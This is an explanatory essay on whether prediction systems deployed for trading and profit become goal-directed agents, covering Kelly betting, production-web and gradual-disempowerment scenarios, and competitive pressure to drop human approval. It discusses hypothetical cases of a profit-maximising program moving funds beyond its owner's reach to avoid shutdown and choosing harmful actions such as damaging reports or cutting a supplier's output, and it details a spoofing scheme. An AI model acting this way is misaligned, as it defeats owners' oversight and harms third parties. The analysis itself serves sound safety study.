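# Whether general predictive systems become goal-directed when deployed for economic ends

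## What it means for a prediction system to become goal-directed

Prediction systems are computer programs that estimate what will happen, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Such a program has no evident goal of changing the world. It produces an estimate, and people decide how to use it. Researchers disagree about whether this stays true when firms use very capable prediction systems to make money. The disagreement matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, because many of the field's concerns are about systems that pursue goals.

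Suppose a firm owns an unusually good predictor of market prices and connects it to a brokerage account that buys when the predictor forecasts a rise and sells when it forecasts a fall. The firm spends the profits on better data, more computing power and larger trades, and the next round of forecasts earns more. After some years the arrangement holds a great deal of money, and an outsider could guess its next move by asking what would make it richer. But neither the firm nor the predictor has acquired a new goal, because the firm wanted to make money from the start and the predictor still turns data into forecasts.

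Small versions of this already exist. Pomerantz (2026) wrote a tutorial for the website of Ethereum, a blockchain network, on building one in Python. The program reads a digital token's current and past prices, sends them in a query to an AI model, receives a projected price, trades on it, waits, and repeats. Pomerantz calls the result an agent, though the forecasting step would be the same in a program that only printed the forecast.

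### Predictors, tools, oracles and agents

A predictor is a system that outputs forecasts, usually as probabilities, and is trained to bring them closer to what actually happens. An example is the weather model behind a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain. A tool, such as a phone's route planner, computes and displays information and leaves every action to a person. An oracle is a system built only to answer questions. A help-desk chatbot that can reply to customers but cannot change their accounts comes close. An agent chooses and carries out actions according to the results it expects from them, as a driverless taxi does when it brakes for a cyclist.

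The categories overlap because they describe different things. The weather model is a predictor because of what it outputs, and part of a tool because of how people use it. Tools and agents are also more alike than their names imply. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes two-step definitions of each from Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that developers build tools instead of agents. Both systems first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, whereas the agent executes the action. By these definitions, the calculation can be identical in both, and adding one step, executing the action, turns a tool into an agent.

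Much of the dispute depends on how a system learns. Both main methods train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, by making many small adjustments to those numbers. In supervised learning, the developers have a correct answer for each example, and every adjustment moves the network's output towards it. A price predictor might learn this way from ten years of market records. The records are fixed, so no forecast can improve its score by changing what happened. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, something scores the consequences, and training makes whatever behaviour earned more reward more likely. If the reward is profit, training will strengthen any habit that raises profit, whether that habit is forecasting the price well or pushing it in a favourable direction.

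In practice, developers combine supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to predict text and then usually go through reinforcement learning. The two can also be combined indirectly, as in chess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how the strongest networks that play without searching through future positions learn by imitation. Developers fit the network to a stronger but slower teacher and then freeze it. The network's training is supervised, but the teacher's games came from a process built to win. So knowing that a system learned under supervision is not enough to tell whether its behaviour will look goal-directed.

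### Goals as a matter of degree

A system is goal-directed to the degree that it changes its behaviour, as circumstances change, to keep bringing about the same result. This excludes systems that produce a result only by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would let water past if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

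Goal-directedness can vary continuously. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end or the other. Its behaviour is strong evidence of a goal if it always heads for the cheese, weaker evidence if it does so four times in five, and no evidence if it moves at random. The paper's measure is also zero for anything the system cannot influence. A weather model therefore has no goal-directedness towards the weather, however accurate it is, because its output does not affect the rain. The same would be true of the trading firm's price predictor if nobody saw its forecasts. Connecting the predictor to a brokerage account would let its forecasts affect the market, which is necessary for it to be goal-directed towards the market but not sufficient.

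Researchers could look for the goal in the system's observed behaviour, in what its training rewarded, or in its internal workings.

The case for judging goal-directedness by behaviour goes back to Dennett (1971), who considered in *Intentional Systems* how to play against a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but neither method is feasible in practice. The opponent does best by asking which move would be most rational given the aim of winning. For Dennett, this predictive success is enough to treat the machine as having goals, and the decision to do so is a practical one. Other writers look for goals in a system's internal states. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires states that encode how things are, states that encode how the system would have them be, and a capacity to act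 on both. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, likewise treat goals as representations, whose content relates to rational behaviour.

In a healthy adult human these places mostly agree, which may be why people rarely separate them. In machines they often disagree.

A thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed in a modest way, because it holds a room near 20 degrees through warm days and cold ones. Yet it is only a switch that responds to temperature, and nothing trained it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain that Dennett regarded it as the borderline case because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues add a test in which a machine that cools replaces the heater. The thermostat would still switch the machine on in a cold room and make the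 room colder, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Much of the goal-directedness therefore belongs to the thermostat together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because a network frozen after training will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, whereas the training process would have.

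A route planner looks goal-directed in its internal workings but not in its outward behavior. It compares many possible paths to a destination and picks the fastest, but all it does with the result is draw a line on a map. If the driver ignores the line and stops for lunch, the planner recalculates the route and does nothing to get the car moving again.

Training a network to imitate can produce something like planning, as it did in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The part of its network that proposes moves is trained by supervised learning to match how often a slower search examined each possible move. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network internally represents future moves and that those representations influence its choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess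 neural networks*, found that it looks up to seven moves ahead, with signs that it evaluates several lines of play.

Leela's planning does not always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move the network favoured at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appeared in a middle layer but was not the final choice, usually because a quieter and safer move replaced it. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The training target does not explain the failures, because it would have put almost all its weight on the winning move. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to counteract its late preference for safety, it played the right move in 71.7 per cent of these cases. These are selected failures in a strong player, so they do not show that Leela generally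 fails to play to win. They do show that finding a plan inside a system does not guarantee that the system will follow it.

Behaviour can also make a system look less goal-directed than it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid towards a target square and decoded a rough map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. An observer who counted only wrong moves would have blamed aimlessness for errors that often came from an inaccurate map. The evidence is less firm than the figure suggests, because the researchers had little success in changing the model's moves by editing single layers.

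Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because no test cleanly separates a goal from a more specific version of it. A trading program's goal might be money, money in this account, or money in this account by Friday. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's later work, suggests dropping the question of whether systems "are" agents and asking how useful it is to view them that way. This seems sensible for the trading firm, and experiments can still test whether the arrangement finds another route to profit when someone closes one.

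### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that a predictor will "become an agent" if firms use it to make money, they may mean any of three things.

Claim (a) is that people will replace the predictor with an agent or build an agent around it. Pomerantz's loop is a small example of the second. The claim can be true even if nothing changes inside the predictor, because developers and managers are the ones who replace it or build around it. The relevant evidence is about costs, profits and what firms choose to build.

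Claim (b) is that the predictor's own training will lead it to steer events. Suppose the firm publishes its forecasts, other traders act on them, and the firm then retrains the predictor on the resulting prices. Those prices depend partly on the forecasts, so training may come to favour forecasts that help make themselves true, without anyone intending it and perhaps without anyone noticing.

Claim (c) is that the whole arrangement of predictor, money and firm behaves as an agent, although the predictor does not change. List's three conditions make the idea fairly precise. The forecasts represent what is likely to happen, the rule "buy what will rise" functions as a desire, and the brokerage account provides the capacity to act. Only the whole arrangement meets all three conditions. A thermostat wired to a heater arguably meets them too, so the conditions alone set a low bar for agency.

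Firms meet a higher standard for agency. List argues that we should accept an organised group as a real agent when we cannot explain its behaviour without ascribing goals to it, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. Pedestrians on a street fail this test, and so do workers on strike, whose joint action still comes from individual people. But the test also implies that the firm in the puzzle was an agent before it bought the predictor, so claim (c) is close to trivial as stated. It becomes interesting when we ask how much of the firm's adaptability would survive if its people stepped back. If the broker introduced a ruinous fee, a manager would stop trading, but a frozen predictor inside a fixed loop would keep trading until the money ran out, unless the loop took account of fees. If the firm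 instead retrained the whole system every month on net profit, the system might adapt without a manager, and we would then have some reason to ascribe to the arrangement a goal that does not depend on anyone's attention.

Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A boom in automated trading products would support (a) but be almost irrelevant to (b). The remedies also differ, because changing training to keep a predictor from steering events would not stop a customer from connecting it to a bank account.

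### What counts as altering the world

Every trade alters the world a little, if only by moving a price. Forecasts can have larger effects by changing what other people do, and profits can pay for lobbying or buy up competitors. The most extreme case is lasting control over resources such as energy, computing power or whole industries, which others could not easily take back. Kenton and colleagues separate incidental influence from directed influence, which would change its form if the world responded differently. A large index fund moves prices incidentally whenever it rebalances, while a small trader who places fake orders to mislead others is trying to move prices. The serious worry is influence that is both large and directed.

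There are four competing views on whether and how a predictor used to make money might become goal-directed. The first is that trading and reinvestment make the whole arrangement an agent. The second is that competition will lead firms to replace tools with agents, and the third is that prediction alone can come to steer events. The fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that capable systems can stay free of goals of their own, either because powerful AI can remain a set of tools or because designers can build and train predictors in ways that keep goals out. The views differ on three questions: how strongly economic pressure favours systems that act without human approval, whether rewarding profit teaches a system to influence the world, and how much power the profits from prediction could buy.

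## The view that trading and reinvestment make the whole arrangement an agent

According to this view, a firm that keeps reinvesting its trading profits will eventually trade enough to change the prices and companies its predictor forecasts. Choosing a trade then means choosing among possible futures, and the arrangement starts to behave as an agent.

### How better forecasts become more capital

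Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The price implies a 50 per cent chance, but the firm's predictor correctly estimates 60 per cent. The firm should clearly buy, but it is less clear how much. If it stakes everything each time, it maximises its expected profit on every bet but will almost certainly go bankrupt, since a single loss is enough. If it always stakes the same small sum, its gains never compound.

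John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, described the solution in 1956. Capital grows fastest in the long run when the bettor stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of it, where p is the bettor's probability and m is the price. Here that is 0.10/0.50, or 20 per cent of the firm's capital. The essayist Gwern works through the same numbers in *Prediction Markets* for a contract on a president's re-election.

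A firm with $1,000 would therefore spend $200 on 400 contracts. It ends with $1,200 if the event happens and $800 if it does not, so the bet multiplies its capital by 1.2 or 0.8. Each multiplier is the predictor's probability for that outcome divided by the market's, which is 0.60/0.50 if the event happens and 0.40/0.50 if it does not. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the same holds for every Kelly bet.

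This links the firm's wealth to a common scoring rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of each ratio above is the predictor's log score minus the market's, so the logarithm of the firm's capital rises by exactly that difference. In the example, the average gain per bet is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. Multiplying capital by a thousand adds 6.91 to its logarithm, which takes about 343 such bets.

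Luck still matters. After 343 bets, about one firm in six would have less than 25 times its starting capital, and about 3 per cent would have lost money. For this reason, cautious bettors often stake less than the formula advises. Staking 10 per cent instead of 20 would keep three-quarters of the average growth. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that staking half the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a forecast midway between one's own and the market's, which here would be 55 per cent. Growth also depends on the predictor being right. If the true chance were 50 per cent, the firm's 20 per cent stakes would typically halve its capital every 34 bets.

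Developers often train predictors to improve their log score. Any improvement in that score relative to the market directly makes capital grow faster, even though the training doesn't involve money. This part of the view is the hardest to dispute because it follows from the arithmetic.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, giving each the same amount of money and a random, fixed belief about how often an event would happen. After 15 rounds the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors were those whose belief was close to two-thirds. Money had moved from bad forecasters to good ones in exactly the proportions given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The market price is an average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so over 150 rounds it followed the observed frequency very closely. The market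 had learned how often the event happened, although no individual bettor had learned anything. Learning is not the same as pursuing a goal, and nothing in the simulation affected whether the event occurred. But the result makes it easier to accept that an arrangement can have an ability that all its parts lack.

The mathematics assumes that each bettor ignores its own effect on the price. That is reasonable for Gwern, who opened an account with $20 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange that capped accounts at $500, but not for a firm that has been winning for years. If the firm puts the probability at 60 per cent and everyone else puts it at 50, a firm with 1 per cent of the money in the market moves the price to 50.1 cents, while a firm with half the money moves it to 55 cents and loses half its advantage. The firm therefore cannot keep growing at its original rate indefinitely,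 and it has started to influence what it forecasts.

### Where a forecast turns into a choice

Legg's (2008) doctoral thesis on the theory of ideal learners, *Machine Super Intelligence*, distinguishes passive settings from active ones. In a passive setting, such as predicting the movements of the planets, nothing the learner does can affect what it will observe next. Legg adds that predicting the stock market may also be passive, but only "assuming that one is not wealthy enough to influence the market". By this standard, a firm that becomes wealthy enough to influence the market can move from passive to active prediction without changing its software.

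A small firm can forecast tomorrow's share price without considering its own trades, but a large firm has to forecast what the price will be if it buys a million shares today and what it will be if it buys none. The developers may add the firm's own order to the predictor's inputs purely for accuracy, because a forecast that leaves out a very large order will be wrong. The predictor can then compare the consequences of different actions, and it needs very little else to become a planner.

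Suppose that the firm is considering an investment in a manufacturer and asks its predictor about three courses of action. The figures are invented.

| Action | Forecast profit | Where the profit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the manufacturer's shares | $2 million | The manufacturer does well, as the predictor expected |
| Buy the shares and publish a damaging report on its main rival | $5 million | Customers leave the rival |
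| Buy the shares, then buy the rival's main supplier and cut its output | $9 million | The rival runs short of parts |

All three forecasts may be accurate and unbiased. The predictor was trained only for accuracy, so it gains nothing from the choice among them. If someone adds one line of code that carries out whichever action has the highest forecast profit, the program will buy the supplier and cut its output. If a regulator blocks the purchase, the program will publish the report instead, and if the firm's lawyers forbid that too, it will buy the shares. That flexibility makes the program goal-directed, even though the predictor has no goals and the added line only finds the largest number in a column.

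Theorists have built their most powerful imaginary agent in the same way. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff designed an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Legg describes how Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. Hutter first made its forecasts depend on the agent's actions, which Legg calls "virtually identical" to the construction for passive prediction. He then had the agent search through all possible futures and take the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power. It matters to the argument because almost all of its intelligence lies in the predictor, and a simple rule for choosing the maximum makes it an agent.

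An accurate predictor does not necessarily make a good agent. Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited total amount of error, even over an infinite sequence, because a wrong forecast does no lasting damage in a passive setting. Agents in general have no comparable guarantee. Legg illustrates this with an agent that faces two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful rewards forever and the other to none. However well it reasons, it may choose wrongly and never get another chance. A real trading firm would face a milder version of this problem. Its predictor would have seen millions of ordinary trades, but perhaps no case in which the firm bought a supplier and cut production. The predictor might also overestimate the profit from publishing a false damaging report if the companies in its records usually made money from damaging reports because the reports were true. The table of actions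 depends on these forecasts, so a firm that trusts them could lose a lot of money.

The rule's time horizon also matters. A program that counts only today's profit would never buy a supplier, because the purchase costs money now and brings in money later. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every round with one that earns 0.1 on average for 90 rounds while it searches for something better, and then earns 1 in every round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with 50 to the second's 19, but behind after 1,000, with 500 to 919. Neither is better in itself, so the system's designer must decide how much to value the distant future. In trading, a long horizon makes it worthwhile to spend money to gain influence.

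In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), the computer scientist Michael Wellman describes a progression much like the one in the table, but for real trading programs. These programs look for arbitrage, meaning profit from differences in the price of the same asset in different places. The mildest passively search for such differences. More aggressive programs try to enlarge them by setting off price movements, for instance with fake orders. Beyond that, a program might create new differences by inventing financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting a market, and at the extreme it might subvert markets maliciously. All the programs have the same aim and differ only in which actions they consider. Wellman presented the progression as a way of thinking about what AI traders might come to do, so it is not evidence that any program has moved from one level to the next without help.

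### Why trading in particular

Some writers on AI safety regard algorithmic trading, in which programs decide what to buy and sell, as a more realistic source of danger than the usual thought experiments. Their case begins with incentives. Trading is lucrative, and programs already do much of it. Because one trader's gain is often another's loss, trading is also partly zero-sum. A trading firm, unlike a bakery with a good recipe, must therefore improve when its rivals do or lose money.

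Even a firm without rivals would have no obvious point at which to stop improving its trading system. It can nearly always use more money, and any amount that would satisfy it may be enough to give it great power. Trading also rewards knowledge of almost everything. A system that understood psychology, technology and politics would forecast prices better, and the same knowledge would help it influence people. Trading programs also pay for themselves long before they match human intelligence, so firms can scale them up gradually and might pass a dangerous level of capability without planning to or noticing.

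The last part of the case is that the amount of money in a particular bank account is easy to specify as a goal, while what we want from a system that runs a hospital is very hard to write down. A developer could train a trading system by ordinary reinforcement learning with the account balance as the reward, and might never need the methods other developers use to convey more complicated wishes. The system could then become very capable without anyone having worked out how to make it safe.

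Wellman shows that traders do race one another for speed. When a trader in New York splits a large order among several exchanges in New Jersey, high-frequency traders see the first part arrive at one exchange and rush to the others before the rest gets there. The contest lasts about 200 microseconds. While trading is continuous, no advantage in speed is too small to matter. But Wellman also describes a remedy, in which an exchange would collect orders and match them once a second, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would be worth nothing. In this case at least, the race has no stopping point because of market rules, which regulators can change.

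Critics also doubt that the most capable systems would appear in trading. A very intelligent system could usually earn more by starting a company with a new product, which a program that can only place orders cannot do. The fastest trading leaves no time to run a large neural network, although one could work slowly in the background and adjust the simpler programs that place the orders. One critic adds that it is hard to see how a trading system would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, unless it was already so intelligent that its job hardly mattered and its makers had badly misjudged it. The reply is that a catastrophe would not require such a misjudgment, because if a trading firm had the most advanced AI in the world, further investment might look profitable at every point until the catastrophe.

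That reply depends on a trading firm being in the lead. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and several other technology companies control leading AI research. None of the companies named is a trading firm, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. This somewhat weakens the argument as a prediction about where advanced AI will come from. It matters less to the argument as an account of what happens when someone uses advanced AI to trade, because a trading firm can rent a general-purpose model from the company that built it. Pomerantz's small program already sends its price queries to such a model.

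### Markets that no one steers

In a broader version of this view, the goal-directed arrangement is larger than any firm. Tim Tyler, in his undated essay *The Awakening Marketplace*, imagines the stock market gradually becoming a very intelligent system. Economists describe ideal decision-makers as maximising utility, a single number that measures how good an outcome is for them. Tyler observes that money already gives people a working measure of this kind, and that traders act as though they want as much of it as possible. The market is a network of human and machine investors who together decide where the world's resources go. Computers would take over the easier decisions and then the harder ones, until they were doing most of this work. Tyler expects such a project to find funding easily, and cites James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007 essentially by using computers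 to trade on the stock market.

Tyler thinks this prospect is more promising than an AI built by a government or an army, and is not especially gloomy about it. Tyler's main worry is that money is a poor measure of what people want. A superintelligent system that aimed to create wealth might take over the World Bank and print dollars. If it valued gold, it might strip-mine the planet, making gold nearly worthless. Aiming at a broad collection of assets would reduce the problem, but Tyler thinks a complete collection would be extremely hard to specify. This counts against the idea that a trading system's goal is trivial to write down, since that is true of the number in an account but not of the prosperity that makes people care about it.

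Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives a fuller account of how such a system could run without anyone in charge. He starts with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person at the front may change several times. The group reliably reaches the restaurant, and it makes little difference who does what. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, argues that roles such as producer and consumer account for what happens in these cases better than the choices of particular firms do.

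Critch then describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that analyses their cash flows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without people or outside supplies. By the time people realise the web no longer serves them, they depend on it too much to stop it. It eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

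Critch tells the story three times, with different details but the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, engineers in another, and in the third the banks adapt to the new companies instead of being bypassed. For Critch, the constant element is competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop by favouring faster producers and removing slower ones, whoever they are. This implies that fixing or closing a single company would achieve little, since another would take its place. However, Critch declines to call the process an agent, arguing that the term would cause more confusion than it is worth. That seems right. The production web resembles an agent because it reaches the same outcome by different routes, but unlike the program with the table of actions, it contains nothing that represents the outcome or compares ways of reaching it.

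*TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell 2023), retells the story and gives a real example of harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. This is good evidence that trading programs can jointly produce something no owner intended. But the crash served no purpose and ended as soon as people intervened, so it does little to show that the programs jointly pursue a goal. In similar cases, even the role of interaction is disputed. Wellman cites one study that documented 18,520 extremely fast price spikes and crashes in five years and attributed them to interacting programs, and another that blamed a special type of order.

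Several critics have asked why the production web would turn against people. If each company's software faithfully served its shareholders, the companies would still automate, trade quickly and reinvest heavily, but they would eventually pay the proceeds to their owners, who would spend them on food and clean air. If oxygen ran short, the software would work on the shortage. The disaster therefore seems to need software that already fails to do what its owners want, so the web adds little to more familiar worries. Defenders answer that small failures can add up. A board has more control if it meets its automated chief executive every week rather than every year, but weekly meetings slow the company down. Each board would like the others to keep meeting weekly, but gives up its own meetings because the others have. The criticism still narrows the claim, because reinvestment alone does not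 separate a company from its owners. Something must also prevent the owners from taking the money out.

A possible candidate is the shrinking role of people in the economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. To make money, a company must therefore usually sell people things they want and pay other people to produce them. Nobody designed this dependence on people as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

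On this account, trading firms have always served human purposes partly because they had to pay people and rely on them to decide how to use the firm's money. AI could change both. If software replaces workers, firms pay people less, and people have less to spend. If software also decides what to invest in, which suppliers to use and whom to hire, people make fewer of the firm's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose to those that do not. They describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but control a falling share of the economy, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Neither outcome requires any single system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that these pressures spread beyond the economy, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence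 laws that might have protected those people.

Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The paper describes a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked strikes, political movements and regulation. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so resistance could begin long before most of the economy was automated. This is a fair criticism of the scenario's overall shape, but it is slightly unfair to the paper, which does ask why people would not notice and stop the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that economic, political and cultural pressures would weaken the means of resistance at the same time. Neither side offers a way to estimate which effect would be stronger. There is at least some evidence of correction in trading, where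 people reversed the flash crash and prosecutors have pursued traders who place fake orders.

### Whose goal is it?

A more basic objection is that the goal belongs to the owner throughout. In the example of the manufacturer, people wrote the list of actions, chose to rank them by profit, and gave the program authority to act. Without any one of these steps, the predictor's forecasts would not have led to action. The program pursues profit in roughly the sense that a hired van heads for Leeds when its driver is going there. Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the thermostat and its designers. If the objection is right, calling the arrangement goal-directed only redescribes a profit-seeking firm with good software, and we should focus on the firm.

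People who hold this view can concede where the goal came from, but they worry about how it changes on its way into the program. An owner who wants to make money normally wants other things too, such as staying out of prison and not putting a rival's employees out of work. After reading the table, this owner might well reject the plan to buy the supplier. The program will not reject it, because its rule uses only forecast profit and no column records the reason for objecting. The arrangement therefore pursues a simpler and more extreme goal than anyone involved has. The owner can add columns, such as the expected cost of lawsuits, or ban certain actions, but this helps only with harms that someone has thought of.

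The owner also has less control over the list of actions than the objection assumes. Three rows are easy to read. But if the owner allows only four simple commands and the program plans ten steps ahead, it chooses among 4^10 sequences, which is more than a million, and nobody will have read them all. Some of those sequences may do things the owner never considered, even though each command is harmless on its own.

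Wellman describes a case from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which a trader named Coscia misled the market using only the ability to place and cancel orders, which almost any trading program must have. Coscia placed an order to buy 17 contracts at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, he added three much larger sell orders, totalling 261 contracts, which gave the impression that many people wanted to sell. The purchase went through at 115.86, and the sell orders were cancelled within about 30 milliseconds. He then used the same trick in reverse to sell the 17 contracts at 115.88. The whole sequence took 609 milliseconds. A person devised this scheme, but it shows that an owner who has approved every command on a short list has not thereby approved, or even foreseen, everything a program could do with them.

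The owner's permission is the firmest of the three. The owner can end the arrangement by closing the account, and nothing in a rule that picks the action with the highest forecast profit prevents this in itself. A problem arises if the program can take an action such as moving the money beyond the owner's reach, looks months ahead, and forecasts the owner's decisions accurately. If it then predicts that the owner may close the account, moving the money will have a higher forecast profit than leaving it, because a closed account earns nothing. The rule will select that action for the same reason that it selected the supplier, even if no one gave the program a wish to survive. A program that can only buy and sell, and counts only today's profit, meets none of these conditions, and its owner can shut it down at any time.

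## The view that competition replaces tools with agents

An owner who personally approves every trade avoids most of the trouble described so far, but approval takes time, and a rival who skips it can act sooner. Many writers on AI expect that under this sort of pressure, firms will replace predictors with agents, or build agents around them, because agents are worth more.

Gwern makes the best-known case for this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that customers will pay more for agents and that agents will also make better predictions. Either claim could be true without the other.

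### Results instead of advice

The economic argument is that people want results, and a tool leaves them with work to do. Someone searching a photo collection cares about finding a particular picture, not about the classifier's error rate. A driver would rather get to the destination without driving than follow directions. A trader would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. An agent that did the work equally well would therefore be worth more to each of these customers than a tool.

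The person who does the remaining work also limits how much a faster program can speed up the whole process. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Suppose a trading decision takes ten minutes, five for the program to find the trade and five for a manager to approve it. A program ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half minutes, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to five, so no improvement in the program can more than double the firm's speed. If the manager takes nine of the ten minutes, even an infinitely fast program makes the firm only 11 per cent faster. In general, if approval takes a fraction h of the original time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h.

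By the same arithmetic, the incentive to remove the manager grows as the program gets faster. When the program and the manager take five minutes each, removing the manager doubles the firm's speed. If the program needs only half a minute, removing the manager makes the firm eleven times as fast, and if it needs three seconds, about a hundred times. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually replace the manager with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is fast or cheap enough.

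How much this matters depends on how much a business gains from speed. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a firm can make one decision, but many businesses care more about how many decisions they make in a day. A lender can hire a second loan officer and review twice as many applications, and few borrowers would go elsewhere because of a five-minute delay. Hiring more people wouldn't help a high-frequency trader, because the opportunity will have gone before anyone reads the screen.

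The person's judgement may also stop improving decisions enough to justify the delay. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People who seldom make decisions themselves also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they always follow the satnav.

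Chess is an easy case for this argument, since the rules never change and every game ends in a clear result. In trading, a manager may reject a trade because it is probably illegal, a judgment that a program scored on profit is not rewarded for learning. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of one fault disabling a whole fleet of machines may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Firms have reason for such fears. At Knight Capital, a faulty trading program ran up losses faster than staff could intervene. Gwern claims only that the pressure to adopt agents will always exist, which is hard to refute and not very informative about timing.

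### Why agents may also predict better

Gwern argues that a cautious society that kept its tools would get worse forecasts than others, in addition to the delay implied by the economic argument. In Gwern's view, a system that chooses what to look up, how long to work on each question and which data to gather will usually learn more than one that takes whatever its developers supply.

Active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from, can require far fewer examples than learning from random ones. If a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, an engineer testing at random temperatures needs roughly a hundred tests to locate the threshold within one degree. An engineer who always tests at the midpoint of the range still in doubt needs seven. Locating it within a tenth of a degree takes roughly a thousand random tests or ten chosen ones. Real problems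 are noisier and the reduction is generally smaller, but it has the same cause. Most data points add little to what a system has already learned, as when a network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat is shown another dog.

Adaptive experiments apply the same idea to data that has not been collected yet. Suppose doctors are comparing two treatments, and the results of one vary three times as much as those of the other. If three-quarters of the patients get the more variable treatment, a trial with 80 patients compares the two as precisely as an evenly split trial with 100. The doctors may not know in advance which treatment is more variable, so they need to adjust the split as results come in. Gwern cites gains of 50 per cent or more for some designs.

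Experiments can also fill gaps that no quantity of existing records would fill. A program that learns Go only from expert games may respond badly to terrible strategies, because experts don't try them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, exploring positions absent from the human records, and Gwern credits those games with raising it from professional to superhuman strength. The trading firm's records have a similar gap wherever nobody has tried a kind of order. An agent could fill it by placing a small order of that kind and observing the result.

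*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, provides some direct evidence from forecasting. It compares several ways of giving a language model access to news, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 when it wrote three queries and was given the results, and 0.1140 when it could plan its own searches and ask follow-up questions. Letting the model direct its own searches therefore accounted for more than a third of the total gain from search, which was fairly small.

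The source of the news mattered at least as much. With a weaker search provider, the model that planned its own searches scored 0.1182, slightly worse than the fixed procedure with the better provider. Tao and Li (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found something similar when they gave different language models the same stored search results for prediction-market questions. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. A person can also choose a good search service, so these results only partly support the argument for agents.

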